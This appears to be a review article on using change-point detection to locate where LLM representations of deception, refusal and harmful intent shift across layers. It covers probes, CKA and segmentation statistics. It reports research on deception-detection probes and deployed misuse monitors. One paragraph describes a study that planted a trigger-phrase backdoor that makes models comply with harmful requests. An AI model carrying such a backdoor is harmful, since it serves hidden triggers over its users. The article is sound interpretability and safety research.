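# Change-point detection across the layers of language models: locating where representations of deception, refusal and user intent shift

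## Layers, probes and the question of where a representation changes

A large language model predicts text by passing it through a stack of processing layers, usually a few dozen. Researchers can record the numbers each layer produces and test whether those numbers distinguish, for example, a harmful request from a harmless one. Many studies then name a layer at which a concept such as deception or refusal emerges. Change-point detection, a family of statistical methods for finding breaks in an ordered series, could help check these claims, because measurements from successive layers form such a series. Whether it suits the task depends on what researchers measure at each layer and what they mean by a change in representation.

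### Layers and the residual stream

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers that often runs to several thousand entries. Each layer then updates the vector at every token position. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the update as two additions. An attention block gathers information from the current and earlier positions and adds its output to the vector. A feedforward block, which works on each position separately, transforms the result and adds its own output. If h is the vector at one position, the effect of layer l is

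hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

where aₗ is the attention output and fₗ the feedforward output. This running vector is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

An activation is any intermediate value that the network computes, but probe research usually uses the word for the residual stream at one position after one layer. Depth is a layer's position in the stack. Researchers often express it as a fraction to compare models of different sizes, so layer 20 of 80 is at depth 0.25. Because each layer only adds to the stream, much of what one layer adds is still there several layers later, and neighbouring layers tend to give similar measurements.

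### Probes and concept directions

To find out whether activations carry information about a concept, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activation at one layer as its input. They collect two sets of texts, for example honest and deceptive answers, run the model on both, and store the residual stream at a chosen layer and token. A linear probe computes a score

s = w·h + b

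where w is a vector of weights and b a constant. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and unspoken deception, uses this form with one extra scaling constant. Training picks the w and b that minimise the average of log(1 + e^(−ys)), where y is +1 for falsehoods and −1 for everything else. The penalty is close to zero when the score is large and has the right sign, and it grows as the score moves the wrong way. Only the probe's weights change; the language model stays as it was.

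A linear probe with thousands of dimensions can perfectly separate a few hundred training texts under almost any labelling, even a random one, so researchers measure its performance on held-out texts. Accuracy is the share of these texts that fall on the correct side of a threshold, and guessing gives 50% when the two classes are equally common. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ordering. For example, if two deceptive answers score 3 and 1 and two honest ones score 2 and 0, three of the four deceptive-honest pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.75.

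Detectors with similar AUROCs near the top of the range can still perform differently in use. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted detectors of harmful requests in 12 small models, using two methods that reached mean AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.975. At a 1% false-alarm rate, one method caught 79.7% of the harmful requests and the other caught 70.6%.

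The slightly weaker of those two methods involves no iterative training at all. It averages the activations of each class and subtracts one mean from the other:

v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

The difference μ₊ − μ₋ is the concept direction, and dividing it by its length gives the unit vector v. The projection v·h then serves as a score for the concept, much like a probe's. Researchers can also try to change the model's behaviour by adding a multiple of v to the residual stream while the model runs, which is called steering.

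The harm direction at a layer depends on where in the text researchers take the activations, so a claim about a layer should include the token position. Llorente-Saguer compared two choices on the same prompts and at the same layer. One used the final token of the formatted prompt, and the other took the maximum of each dimension over all the prompt's tokens. The two directions were about 73° apart, but each still separated harmful from benign prompts well when applied to activations extracted by the other method.

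### What the labels stand for

A probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may not be the concept the researcher meant to study. In Llorente-Saguer's data, the harmful prompts all ended in a full stop and the benign ones typically did not, so a probe that detected only punctuation would have scored almost perfectly before he removed the punctuation. Other accidental differences are harder to spot, and most of the skill in this field lies in building pairs of examples that differ in only one respect.

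Studies of deception usually use a pair of contrasting instructions. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, place the same factual statement after a system prompt that tells the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. They feed the statement in as the model's reply and discard the last five tokens, so the probe's input is "The blue whale is the", without the word that makes the sentence true or false. Only the instruction differs between the two cases, so the label strictly indicates which instruction preceded the statement.

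Worries about deceptive AI tend to concern strategic deception, a term that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. This definition excludes mistakes and false statements made without deceptive intent. They think it unclear whether it includes a model that plays a deceptive character on request. Many probes measure something narrower. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes and concludes that some of those presented as deception probes were in effect trained as lie detectors. The pair of contrasting instructions used to train a probe also matters a great deal. When Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on one model, the choice of pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC and the choice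 of layer for 2.7%. They tried only three layers, so the second figure probably understates the effect of depth, but two "deception" curves built from different prompts may well describe different things.

Studies also need to separate harmfulness from refusal, because a model usually refuses harmful requests. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this by including harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that close the user's turn, they clustered by whether the model went on to refuse. A study cannot tell the two concepts apart if it contrasts only refused harmful requests with accepted harmless ones.

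"User intent" has the widest range of meanings. *Latent Undertow* (2026) treats it as a binary label that separates ordinary requests from prompt injections, jailbreak attempts, unsafe requests and scams, which makes it close to a label for harmfulness. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) studies communicative intent, meaning what a person wants from a reply. It compares a probe on the model's state just before the reply with a classifier that uses only which words the message contains, to check that the probe detects more than vocabulary. Related work studies user attributes that no message states outright, such as expertise.

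### Four claims about location

Once researchers have a probe score or a direction for every layer, they can plot it against depth. Statements about the resulting depth curve tend to conflate four different claims.

One kind of change is that a concept becomes readable at a certain layer. The onset layer is the first at which a probe's accuracy is reliably above chance, and how far above chance it must be depends on the amount of data. The accuracy of a probe that guesses at random varies around 50% with a standard deviation of five percentage points on 100 held-out examples, but only half a point on 10,000. A larger test set can therefore reveal a weak signal in earlier layers, which moves the onset layer earlier even though the model hasn't changed.

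Saying that a concept is most readable at a layer means that probe accuracy peaks there. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025), for instance, reports that deception probes are near 50% accuracy in early layers, best in the middle and slightly worse towards the end. But accuracy would peak at some layer even if the differences between layers were only noise, and when accuracy is similar across many layers, a handful of test examples may determine which layer scores highest.

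A concept's direction can also change across layers while the concept remains just as readable. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) computed the direction from false to true statements twice at each layer, once under instructions to be honest and once under instructions to lie. Measured by cosine similarity, the two directions were nearly parallel in early layers, diverged through the middle layers, and were almost opposite by the late layers. A probe trained separately at each layer can miss this rotation because it learns the new direction. Yang and colleagues then copied the activity of a few attention heads from lying runs into honest ones, which shifted both the answers and the rotation. They take this as a sign that the two have a common cause, but say it does not directly establish that the rotation causes the lying.

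Testing the remaining claim, that a concept affects behaviour from a layer onwards, requires an intervention. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) studied how Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer model, represents its conversation partner's expertise, which it could infer only from how the partner wrote. Probe accuracy across the four expertise levels peaked at 79% at layer 8, against 25% for chance, and fell to near chance by layer 40. They then took the difference in activations between paired dialogues that differed in one speaker's expertise, added it at a chosen layer, and measured how much of it reached the last layer, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The result was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36, and above 0.90 from layer 40.

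Some of that rise comes from the method, since a change injected close to the point of measurement passes through fewer layers. The measure is also a probe's confidence rather than the model's behaviour. The model's next-token predictions are stronger evidence, because late injections altered about a third of the five most likely tokens, while injections at layer 8 altered almost none. The study covers one model and 28 synthetic dialogues, so the exact layers may not generalise, but the gap between where the concept was most readable and where it had an effect is very wide.

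A successful probe shows that information can be recovered from a layer, but not that the model uses it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, removed the internal features that fed a toxicity probe in a small model, Gemma-2-2B. The mean probe score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, but the most likely next token stayed the same in every case. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, swapping some middle-layer activations changed the answer, although probes recovered little of the count from them.

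### Why the location matters

Developers who want to monitor a model need a layer where the concept is easy to read, whether or not the model acts on it there. Probes appeal to them because they add only a small calculation to activations the model already computes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that a probe which passed only uncertain cases to a language model made fewer errors than the language model alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. Their findings informed the misuse probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues used a layer from the middle of the model, while *Telling FIBS* reads six fixed relative depths between 0.3 and 0.9. According to *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), researchers typically choose a layer either by a rule of thumb of this kind or by training a probe at every layer and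 keeping the best.

A probe's accuracy can be a poor guide to which layer to steer. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this with emotions in three models that handle text, sound and images. In one model, the probe did best at the last of 28 layers, but steering towards joy there worked no better than adding a random vector. Steering at four earlier layers together had about 26 times the effect of steering at the last layer. That ratio overstates the advantage of the earlier layers because it compares four injections with one. A single injection at layer 18 had about seven times the effect of one at the last layer, with an uncertainty range that just included zero. Across the three models, the best relative depth for steering was between 0.48 and 0.74, while the best for reading ranged from 0.29 to 1 (the last layer).

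The layer where a representation changes can also help show what the model is computing, and so what has gone wrong when it misbehaves. A model that recognises a harmful request but fails to refuse it needs a different fix from one that never recognises the harm. Llorente-Saguer found that harmful requests were about as easy to detect after other people had removed the models' refusal direction, with AUROC within 0.003 of the original models. If recognition consistently appeared some layers before refusal, that order would be evidence about how recognition leads to refusal, but only if neither layer was an artefact of noise or of the rule used to select it.

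### Change points as a test

Change-point detection can test such a claim. A detector compares two descriptions of a depth curve, one in which the same behaviour holds throughout and one in which it switches after some layer. It reports a change point, the position of the switch, only if the second description fits better by more than chance would produce if there were no switch (the null). Researchers who can calculate or simulate the null can also state a false detection rate, the share of curves without a real change on which the method still reports one. The informal rules now in use have no such rate. Palit and colleagues define a "belief point" as the layer with the largest single-step rise in probe score, a rule that returns a layer even when the curve climbs steadily with a little noise. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, argues that concepts form over stretches of depth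 rather than at one best layer, and marks out those stretches across 35 models, deliberately without a significance threshold. A formal test would supply the threshold if its assumptions hold for a series of a few dozen points in which each layer builds on the one before.

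## What is measured at each layer

A change-point detector looks for breaks in whatever quantity a researcher measures at each layer, so the same model can show a sharp break in one quantity and none in another. Some of these quantities describe a single concept and need labelled examples, while others compare whole layers without reference to any concept.

### Separation between two classes

The most common depth curve plots a probe's accuracy or AUROC on held-out examples. Neither score can rise once the probe sorts every example correctly. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of reasoning and memorisation in a 28-layer model, reports an AUROC of about 0.994 at the start of the stack and 1 by about layer 12, so the curve can't rise any further in later layers. Curves can also be nearly flat for other reasons. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of how languages change over time, scored layers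 at three depths in four models by selectivity (a probe's accuracy minus that of a control probe trained on shuffled labels). The best and second-best depths differed by only 0.002 to 0.026.

The raw probe score s has no upper limit, and because each layer has its own probe, scores from different layers are not on a common scale. A probe that separates its training examples perfectly can keep reducing its training loss by enlarging its weights, so the size of its scores depends on when training stops or how strongly training discourages large weights. A jump in the average score between two layers may reflect only these training effects.

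A standardised distance between the classes avoids both problems. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, divides the distance between the class means by the typical spread within a class:

S = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ / √(½(tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋))

Here tr Σ is the sum of the variances of all dimensions within one class. Doubling every activation leaves S unchanged, and S can keep rising after accuracy has reached 100%. S has a weakness because tr Σ includes dimensions unrelated to the concept. Suppose activations have 4,000 dimensions, each with a variance of 1, and the class means are 6 apart in just one of them. A probe on that dimension classifies about 99.9% of examples correctly, yet S is only about 0.095. If the variance of the other dimensions halved at the next layer, S would rise by about 40% even though the classes would be no easier to separate.

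### The direction that separates them

Cosine similarity between two concept directions is 1 if they are parallel, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose positive and negative examples sit at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) at one layer, and at (0, 1) and (0, −1) at the next. If a new probe is trained at each layer, accuracy is perfect at both, so the accuracy curve is flat. But the direction has turned by 90°, so the cosine similarity is 0 and the first probe could not separate the examples at the second layer.

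Turns of nearly this size are common. Henry compared each concept's direction at the two ends of the stretch of layers around its main peak in S. Across 17 concepts in 29 models the average cosine was 0.285, an angle of about 73°, whereas estimation error alone would give about 0.970. He measures rotation from one layer to the next as

ωₗ = 1 − |uₗ · uₗ₋₁|

where uₗ is the unit concept direction at layer l. Because of the absolute value, a complete reversal counts as no rotation. This matters for the truth direction, which Yang and colleagues found nearly opposite in late layers under honest and lying instructions. On an absolute scale, a cosine that fell steadily from 1 to −1 would appear to fall and then recover, with a sharp turn at zero that a detector could mistake for a change point.

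Yang and colleagues' curve compares two conditions at the same layer, not one condition at two layers. If both directions rotate together across layers, the cosine between them stays the same. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) relies on this to compare steering directions, and warns against averaging each direction over layers first, since that mixes almost perpendicular vectors. The curve also depends on how the directions are estimated. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, the cosine between the probe's weights and the difference in class means was above 0.95 in the earliest layers but fell to just over 0.75 near layer 15, so the two methods would give different estimates of rotation in the middle of the network.

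### Similarity between whole layers

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two layers arrange the same inputs in the same way. Let X and Y hold the activations at the two layers, with one row per input and one column per dimension, after subtracting each column's mean. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An equivalent calculation builds a table for each layer with the inner product of every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. It runs from 0 to 1. If two burglary questions lie close together and far from a recipe at both layers, CKA will tend to be high, even if every vector has turned in the meantime. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) makes the same point about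 two versions of a model: if training only rotated the space, CKA would stay near 1 however far the cosine similarity fell.

One way to turn CKA into a curve over depth is to plot it for each pair of adjacent layers. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) instead lists each layer's CKA similarity to every layer, compares that list with the next layer's, and treats large differences as boundaries between compartments.

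Accumulation in the residual stream shapes these curves even when every layer contributes equally. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) uses as a reference an idealised model in which every layer adds an update of similar size that is unrelated to all the others. In this model, the CKA between layer l and a later layer m is l/m, because the later layer still contains the first l updates. It is 0.5 between layers 1 and 2, 0.91 between layers 10 and 11, and 0.97 between layers 30 and 31, so the early layers appear to change the representation most.

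Gahtan and colleagues combine the similarities at all distances into a single number, the effective depth:

D = L / (1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/L) ρ(k))

where L is the number of layers, k runs from 1 to L − 1, and ρ(k) is the average CKA between layers k apart. D equals L if the layers have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. The idealised model gives 2L/(L + 1), which is below 2 at any depth, and 15 of the 16 language models they measured fell lower still. They attribute most of the remaining gap to updates that resemble one another, and caution that a low value doesn't mean the model wastes its layers.

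CKA is also a poor detector of any particular concept. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that a component's influence on CKA grows with the square of its variance. A concept with a tenth of the dominant component's variance therefore has about a hundredth of its influence, and could appear or vanish with almost no change in CKA. Conversely, *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can lower the CKA between otherwise identical representations.

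Usama and Chang (2026) compared probes with CKA in *The System Prompt Illusion*. They ran 100 queries through 17 models with and without each of 20 system prompts, and computed the CKA between the two versions at every layer. In the 14 smaller models, a probe identified the category of system prompt with a mean accuracy of 97.8%, where chance was 21%, and its accuracy was at least 85% at every layer. CKA ranged from 0.88 to 1 and dropped only at some layers. Because the same few prompts recurred with every query, the probe may have recognised individual prompts rather than categories, but in either case information about the system prompt was present at layers where CKA barely changed.

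Prompts that assigned a persona lowered CKA below 0.95 at about half of the layers. Safety instructions did so at 7.3% of layers, close to the 4.9% for minimal prompts. The CKA curve for "You have no restrictions" had a mean correlation of 0.997 with the curve for restrictive safety instructions, and Usama and Chang infer that the two engage the same computational pathways. But CKA measures the size of a change in representations, not its direction, so opposite instructions could produce matching curves through different changes.

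The 0.95 threshold has some statistical support. CKA between two halves of the data under the same prompt averages 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003, so the threshold is about 16 standard deviations below the average (the paper says 300). A value below the threshold shows that representations under two prompts differ at a layer, but it doesn't show an abrupt change between that layer and the next. To locate such a change, the paper defines an "integration point" as the steepest single drop in CKA. This rule selects a layer whenever CKA falls, even if the decline is gradual. The integration point is in the first 6% of layers in two models and in the last 6% in several others.

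### The "change-point layers" study

In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) call layers where CKA indicates a large shift "change-point layers". They record the last token's activations at every layer, compute the CKA between pairs of layers, and average the similarities for each layer. The layers with the lowest averages are the change-point layers, and the experiments generally use the lowest five.

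Liu and colleagues' main claim is that these layers predict where fine-tuning (further training on a specific dataset) will have the most effect. They fine-tuned five models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on five datasets covering general instructions, school mathematics and question answering. They then restored a group of five consecutive layers to its state before fine-tuning and measured how much the test loss rose. They repeated this at different depths to produce a second depth curve, which shows how much each group of layers mattered to what the model had learned.

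Each model produced similar CKA patterns and similar rankings of important layers across datasets, while different models produced different patterns on the same dataset. This is what they mean by "data-oblivious". Restoring layers with low average CKA also tended to do the most damage. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rank correlation between average CKA and loss was −0.84 on both BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems.

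Some of that agreement may come from smoothing. Neighbouring groups of five share four layers, which smooths the loss curve, and two smooth curves of about 30 points can correlate strongly by chance. On BoolQ the correlation strengthened from −0.70 to −0.92 as the group grew from three layers to seven, though on GSM8K it was strongest at five.

The study contains no change-point test. It calls the five lowest layers on each curve change points, so even a curve that is flat apart from noise would have five. The rank correlations measure agreement between curves, not whether either has a break. The study reports no false detection rate.

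The layers it selects have practical value. Liu and colleagues trained models on harmful instructions, half of which contained a trigger phrase, to create a backdoor that makes the model comply when the phrase appears. GPT-4 gave the highest harmfulness score to 35.0% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's test responses after ordinary fine-tuning, 17.7% when they froze the five layers with the highest average CKA, and 9.0% when they froze the five with the lowest. The order was the same for Llama-2-13B-Chat and Phi-3-Mini. A comparison with other layers at similar depths would help show whether the CKA shift itself matters or just the position in the stack.

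None of this links the shift to a safety concept. Liu and colleagues removed the highest-variance principal component at layer 12, the change-point layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The content of 87% of the answers stayed the same, and the most common effect was a change in formatting, such as a stock opening phrase. Removing the top three components made the model explain its reasoning on each option of a multiple-choice question. A detector applied to this CKA curve might therefore find a real change in how the model prepares the form of an answer, which a researcher could easily misread as a shift in the representation of deception.

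The effect of fine-tuning appears in different layers depending on the measure. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, restoring middle layers did the most damage. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) computed CKA between the original and fine-tuned versions of four models and found the largest differences in later layers. These results are compatible because changes made by early layers stay in the residual stream and add to the difference at every later layer.

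### Sparse features and early decoding

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of thousands of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, used such features to compare models told to answer honestly, deceptively or without either instruction. If A and B are the sets of features active under two instructions, their overlap is

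|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two conditions share 80 features and each has 20 of its own, their overlap is 80/120, or 0.67. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the overlap between honest and deceptive conditions fell steeply between layers 10 and 16, while the overlap between honest and neutral conditions stayed above 0.80 throughout. Probes trained to predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False" worked under all three instructions, with accuracy peaking near layer 14. Although both curves come from the same texts, they describe different changes, because the overlap measures the effect of the instruction and probe accuracy measures how well the answer can be predicted.

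The overlap also gives every active feature equal weight. Long and colleagues count a feature as active if its mean activation exceeds one millionth, so a single activation above 0.005 across 5,000 texts is enough. Each layer has its own autoencoder with its own features, so a difference in quality between two autoencoders can also produce a step in the curve.

The logit lens measures how close the model is to a particular output. Normally only the last layer's activation passes through the output head, the final step that gives each token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The logit lens applies the same step to a middle layer:

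zₗ = W · norm(hₗ)

where norm is the model's final normalisation and W converts the result into logits. Researchers then follow the rank of a chosen word. If 40 words have higher logits than "Sorry" at layer 15 and none do at layer 20, its rank has moved from 41 to 1.

A word's rank can jump when two nearly equal logits swap places, and it can stay at 1 while the model becomes far more certain. The result also depends on which word is tracked, since "I" can begin either a refusal or a helpful reply. Middle layers may also hold information that the output head cannot decode, so a late rise in rank may show when the model converts a decision into words, not when it reached the decision. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes* calls such measurements "output-mediated" and therefore also uses CKA. Jung and Jung (2026), in *Tracing Logit Trajectories Across Layer Depth*, keep the whole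 vector of logit changes between adjacent layers and report that single similarity or divergence scores often lose patterns that the vectors retain.

### Length and curvature of the path

The activations at successive layers also form a path, which researchers can describe without choosing a concept or an output word. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, measure its length by adding up the distances between successive layers. Their measure of curvature is the angle between successive updates:

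κₗ = arccos( (vₗ · vₗ₊₁) / (‖vₗ‖ ‖vₗ₊₁‖) ), with vₗ = hₗ − hₗ₋₁

In three small models, mean curvature was 0.71 to 0.83 radians for reasoning prompts and 0.27 to 0.31 for prompts that differed only in wording. Unrelated updates in a space with this many dimensions would be almost at right angles (1.57 radians), so on these figures the updates from successive layers point in broadly similar directions even during reasoning.

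Pandey and colleagues also plot the cosine similarity between activations at adjacent layers and divide the curve into three phases of computation. They place the boundaries at one quarter and three quarters of the depth in every model, so the consistency they report across models is partly a result of that choice. Their numbers also need replication, because the caption of a figure on ambiguous words mentions "mock data" and gives a different ratio from the main text.

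### Choices that move the curve

Activations get longer with depth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) says they commonly grow by several orders of magnitude between the input and the last layers, while *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth by factors of 1.5 to 4.4 over the layers it analysed in three models. In one of these, GPT-2 small, activations grew by about 11% per layer. At that rate, a gap between classes that stays a fixed share of the activation's length doubles in under seven layers, and its largest absolute increases come in the last layers. This growth inflates raw distances, projections onto a unit direction and path length, but it does not affect AUROC, cosine similarity, CKA or S as long as all activations at a layer grow by the same factor.

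Growth in the stream's norm still affects cosine similarity between adjacent layers indirectly. A perpendicular update of length 1 rotates a vector of length 2 by 27°, but a vector of length 10 by only 6°. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) found that the total rotation in standard models levels off with depth in this way. A curve of adjacent-layer similarity can therefore rise and flatten without any change in how the model handles a concept.

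Pooling, which averages activations over the tokens of a text, also distorts the measurement because the first token often has a very large activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, this activation peaks at layer 2 at 310 times the usual length, so in a text of 100 tokens it would outweigh all the others in the average. When Gahtan and colleagues left out the first token, the gap between Llama's effective depth and their idealised reference grew from 24% to 41%. Gemma-3-12B had been the only model above the reference, but it fell below under every such correction, including scaling each token's activation to length 1 before averaging.

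Using a single token avoids that problem but ties the curve to one position. Long and colleagues take the last token before the answer and rescale each dimension at every layer before training their probes. The choice of position also determines what CKA compares. In Usama and Chang's calculation, each row is a token of the same query, so CKA reflects how the model arranges the parts of one text. In Liu and colleagues' calculation, each row is the last token of a different text. A signal that appears only at the end of a prompt, as Zhao and colleagues found for refusal, would affect one or a few rows in the first design but could affect every row in the second.

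## How change-point detection works, and what it assumes about layers

A depth curve is an ordered list of numbers, y₁ to y_L, one for each of the L layers. A change-point method divides the list into consecutive segments so that the values within each segment follow the same pattern. Statisticians have worked on this problem since E. S. Page introduced the CUSUM algorithm in 1954. *A Bayesian framework for change-point detection with uncertainty quantification* (Berlind, Cappello and Madrid Padilla, 2025) lists applications that range from interest rates to deforestation. Online methods analyze a series as it arrives, while offline methods analyze the complete series at once. Offline methods suit layers because a researcher can record every layer in a single run of the model.

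### Cost and penalty

Many offline methods choose the segmentation that minimises

C(segment 1) + C(segment 2) + … + β · (number of breaks)

where C measures how much the values within a segment differ from one another. For a change in the mean, C is the sum of squared differences between the values and their segment's mean. The penalty β is the price of each break. Without it, the best segmentation would always put every layer in a segment of its own, at a cost of zero.

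Suppose a probe has these accuracies over 12 layers: .50 .51 .49 .50 .52 .79 .80 .81 .80 .79 .80 .81. Their mean is 0.677, which is not close to any of them, so fitting all 12 layers as one segment gives a large squared error. A break after layer 5 gives two segments with means of 0.504 and 0.800, and the error almost disappears.

| Breaks | Squared error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2565 | 0.2565 |
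| After layer 4 | 0.0692 | 0.0692 + β |
| After layer 5 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 + β |
| After layer 6 | 0.0690 | 0.0690 + β |
| After layers 4 and 5 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 + 2β |

The break after layer 5 reduces the fitting error by about 0.2555, so it is included whenever the penalty β is lower than that. The best additional break would put the 0.52 at layer 5 in its own segment and reduce the error by another 0.0003. Any β between 0.0003 and 0.2555 therefore produces exactly one break. The upper limit is about 800 times the lower one, so the result hardly depends on the penalty.

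Real curves are rarely so clear, and when they aren't, the result depends on the choice of β. A common choice for a change in the mean, derived from the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), is 2σ² log L, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The accuracies in the example scatter around their segment means by about 0.01, so β is 0.0005 and the method finds one break. This penalty balances fit against complexity but does not by itself set the false detection rate, which a researcher has to measure by running the method on curves without a change.

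### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, looks for a single change in the mean. The classic statistic for a complete series, as *Recursive Multiple Change Point Detection of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) gives it, compares the running total up to layer k with the total expected if the mean never changed:

Sₖ = (1/√L) · [ (y₁ + … + yₖ) − (k/L)(y₁ + … + y_L) ]

The 12 accuracies in the example add up to 8.12, so five average layers would add up to 3.383. The first five add up to 2.52, which is 0.863 less. Dividing the difference by √12 gives S₅ = −0.249. The neighbouring values are −0.204 and −0.217, so the statistic is furthest from zero after layer 5. The test reports a change if this largest distance exceeds a critical value. For a long series with independent noise, that value is 1.36σ at the 5% level, or about 0.014 here.

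Sₖ also equals the mean before the break minus the mean after it, multiplied by k(L − k)/L^1.5. This multiplier is smallest near the ends, where one of the means covers few layers and is therefore noisy. With independent noise in a 32-layer model, the difference between layer 1 and the mean of the other 31 layers is about 2.9 times as noisy as the difference between the means of the two halves. The squared-error cost corrects for this exactly, so noise has the same influence at every position. The classic CUSUM overcorrects and is biased towards breaks near the middle, while an unweighted difference of means is biased towards the ends.

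Ailliot, Derrien and Niass (2025), in *Note on a non-parametric method for change-point detection*, measured this trade-off using tests that compare ranks instead of means. Their simulated series had 57 points, about as long as the depth curve of a large model. A test weighted towards the middle of the series had more power than its standardised equivalents when the change came after point 20, but the standardised tests were clearly better when it came after point 10. A researcher who expects a concept to appear in the first few layers should therefore avoid the classic weighting.

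Page's original CUSUM works online. It keeps a running score

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + Zᵢ)

and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h. Zᵢ is the logarithm of how much more probable the new observation is after the change than before it. Evidence against a change lowers the score, but never below zero, so a long quiet period cannot delay a later alarm. A higher h gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies this rule to the successive reasoning steps of a language model, and *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies it to generated tokens to find where a hallucination begins. Both follow the model along a text, not through its layers.

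### Finding several breaks

Binary segmentation extends a single-break method to several breaks. It finds the best break in the whole series, keeps it if it improves the fit by more than the penalty, and then repeats the search within each part until no new break passes this test. The method is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders an earlier break, and it can miss changes that cancel out.

A probe might have an accuracy of 0.5 in layers 1 to 4, 0.8 in layers 5 to 8, and 0.5 again in layers 9 to 12. Treating all 12 layers as a single segment gives a squared error of 0.24. The best single break reduces this by only 0.06, because one of the two resulting segments still mixes high and low values. If the penalty β is 0.08 per break, binary segmentation reports no change. But the two correct breaks together remove the whole error for a total penalty of 0.16, so an exact search finds both. Some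 concepts have accuracy curves of this shape, such as the conversation partner's expertise, which Okamoto and Sarti studied.

An exact search has to consider every combination of breaks, and a 32-layer model has more than two billion. Dynamic programming makes this manageable by building up the answer one layer at a time. If F(t) is the lowest total cost for the first t layers, then

F(t) = min over s < t of [ F(s) + C(s + 1, …, t) + β ]

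where s is the position of the last break and F(0) is set to −β so that the first segment is free. The best segmentation up to layer t must contain the best segmentation up to its last break, so the method can reuse every earlier result.

PELT (pruned exact linear time), which Killick and colleagues introduced in 2012, speeds up the search by discarding positions that can no longer be the last break. In the 12-layer example with β = 0.01, one unbroken segment over the first six layers gives a total of 0.0687. A break after layer 5 reduces the total to 0.0105. The difference is greater than β, so adding a second break after layer 6 would give a lower total than extending the unbroken segment, whatever the later accuracies are. PELT therefore never considers that segment again.

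Pruning reduces the running time without affecting which change points are detected. It helps with series of many thousands of points, but an 80-layer model has only 3,240 possible segments, which a computer can evaluate almost instantly. For depth curves, the important choices are the cost function, the penalty and the minimum segment length.

### Changes other than the mean

A curve can change without its mean changing. Suppose a score is 0.64, 0.66, 0.65, 0.65 over four layers and 0.55, 0.75, 0.55, 0.75 over the next four. Both halves have a mean of 0.65, so a break between them does not reduce the squared error, although the score varies far more in the second half.

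Kernel methods can detect this kind of change. A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures the similarity of two observations. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is exp(−(x − y)²/2h²), which is 1 for identical values and approaches 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth h sets how far apart two values must be to count as different. For a segment of m observations, the kernel cost is

C = Σᵢ k(yᵢ, yᵢ) − (1/m) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ)

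which is low when all the values in the segment resemble one another. With h = 0.05, the eight scores above cost about 4.5 as one segment and 2.1 with a break in the middle.

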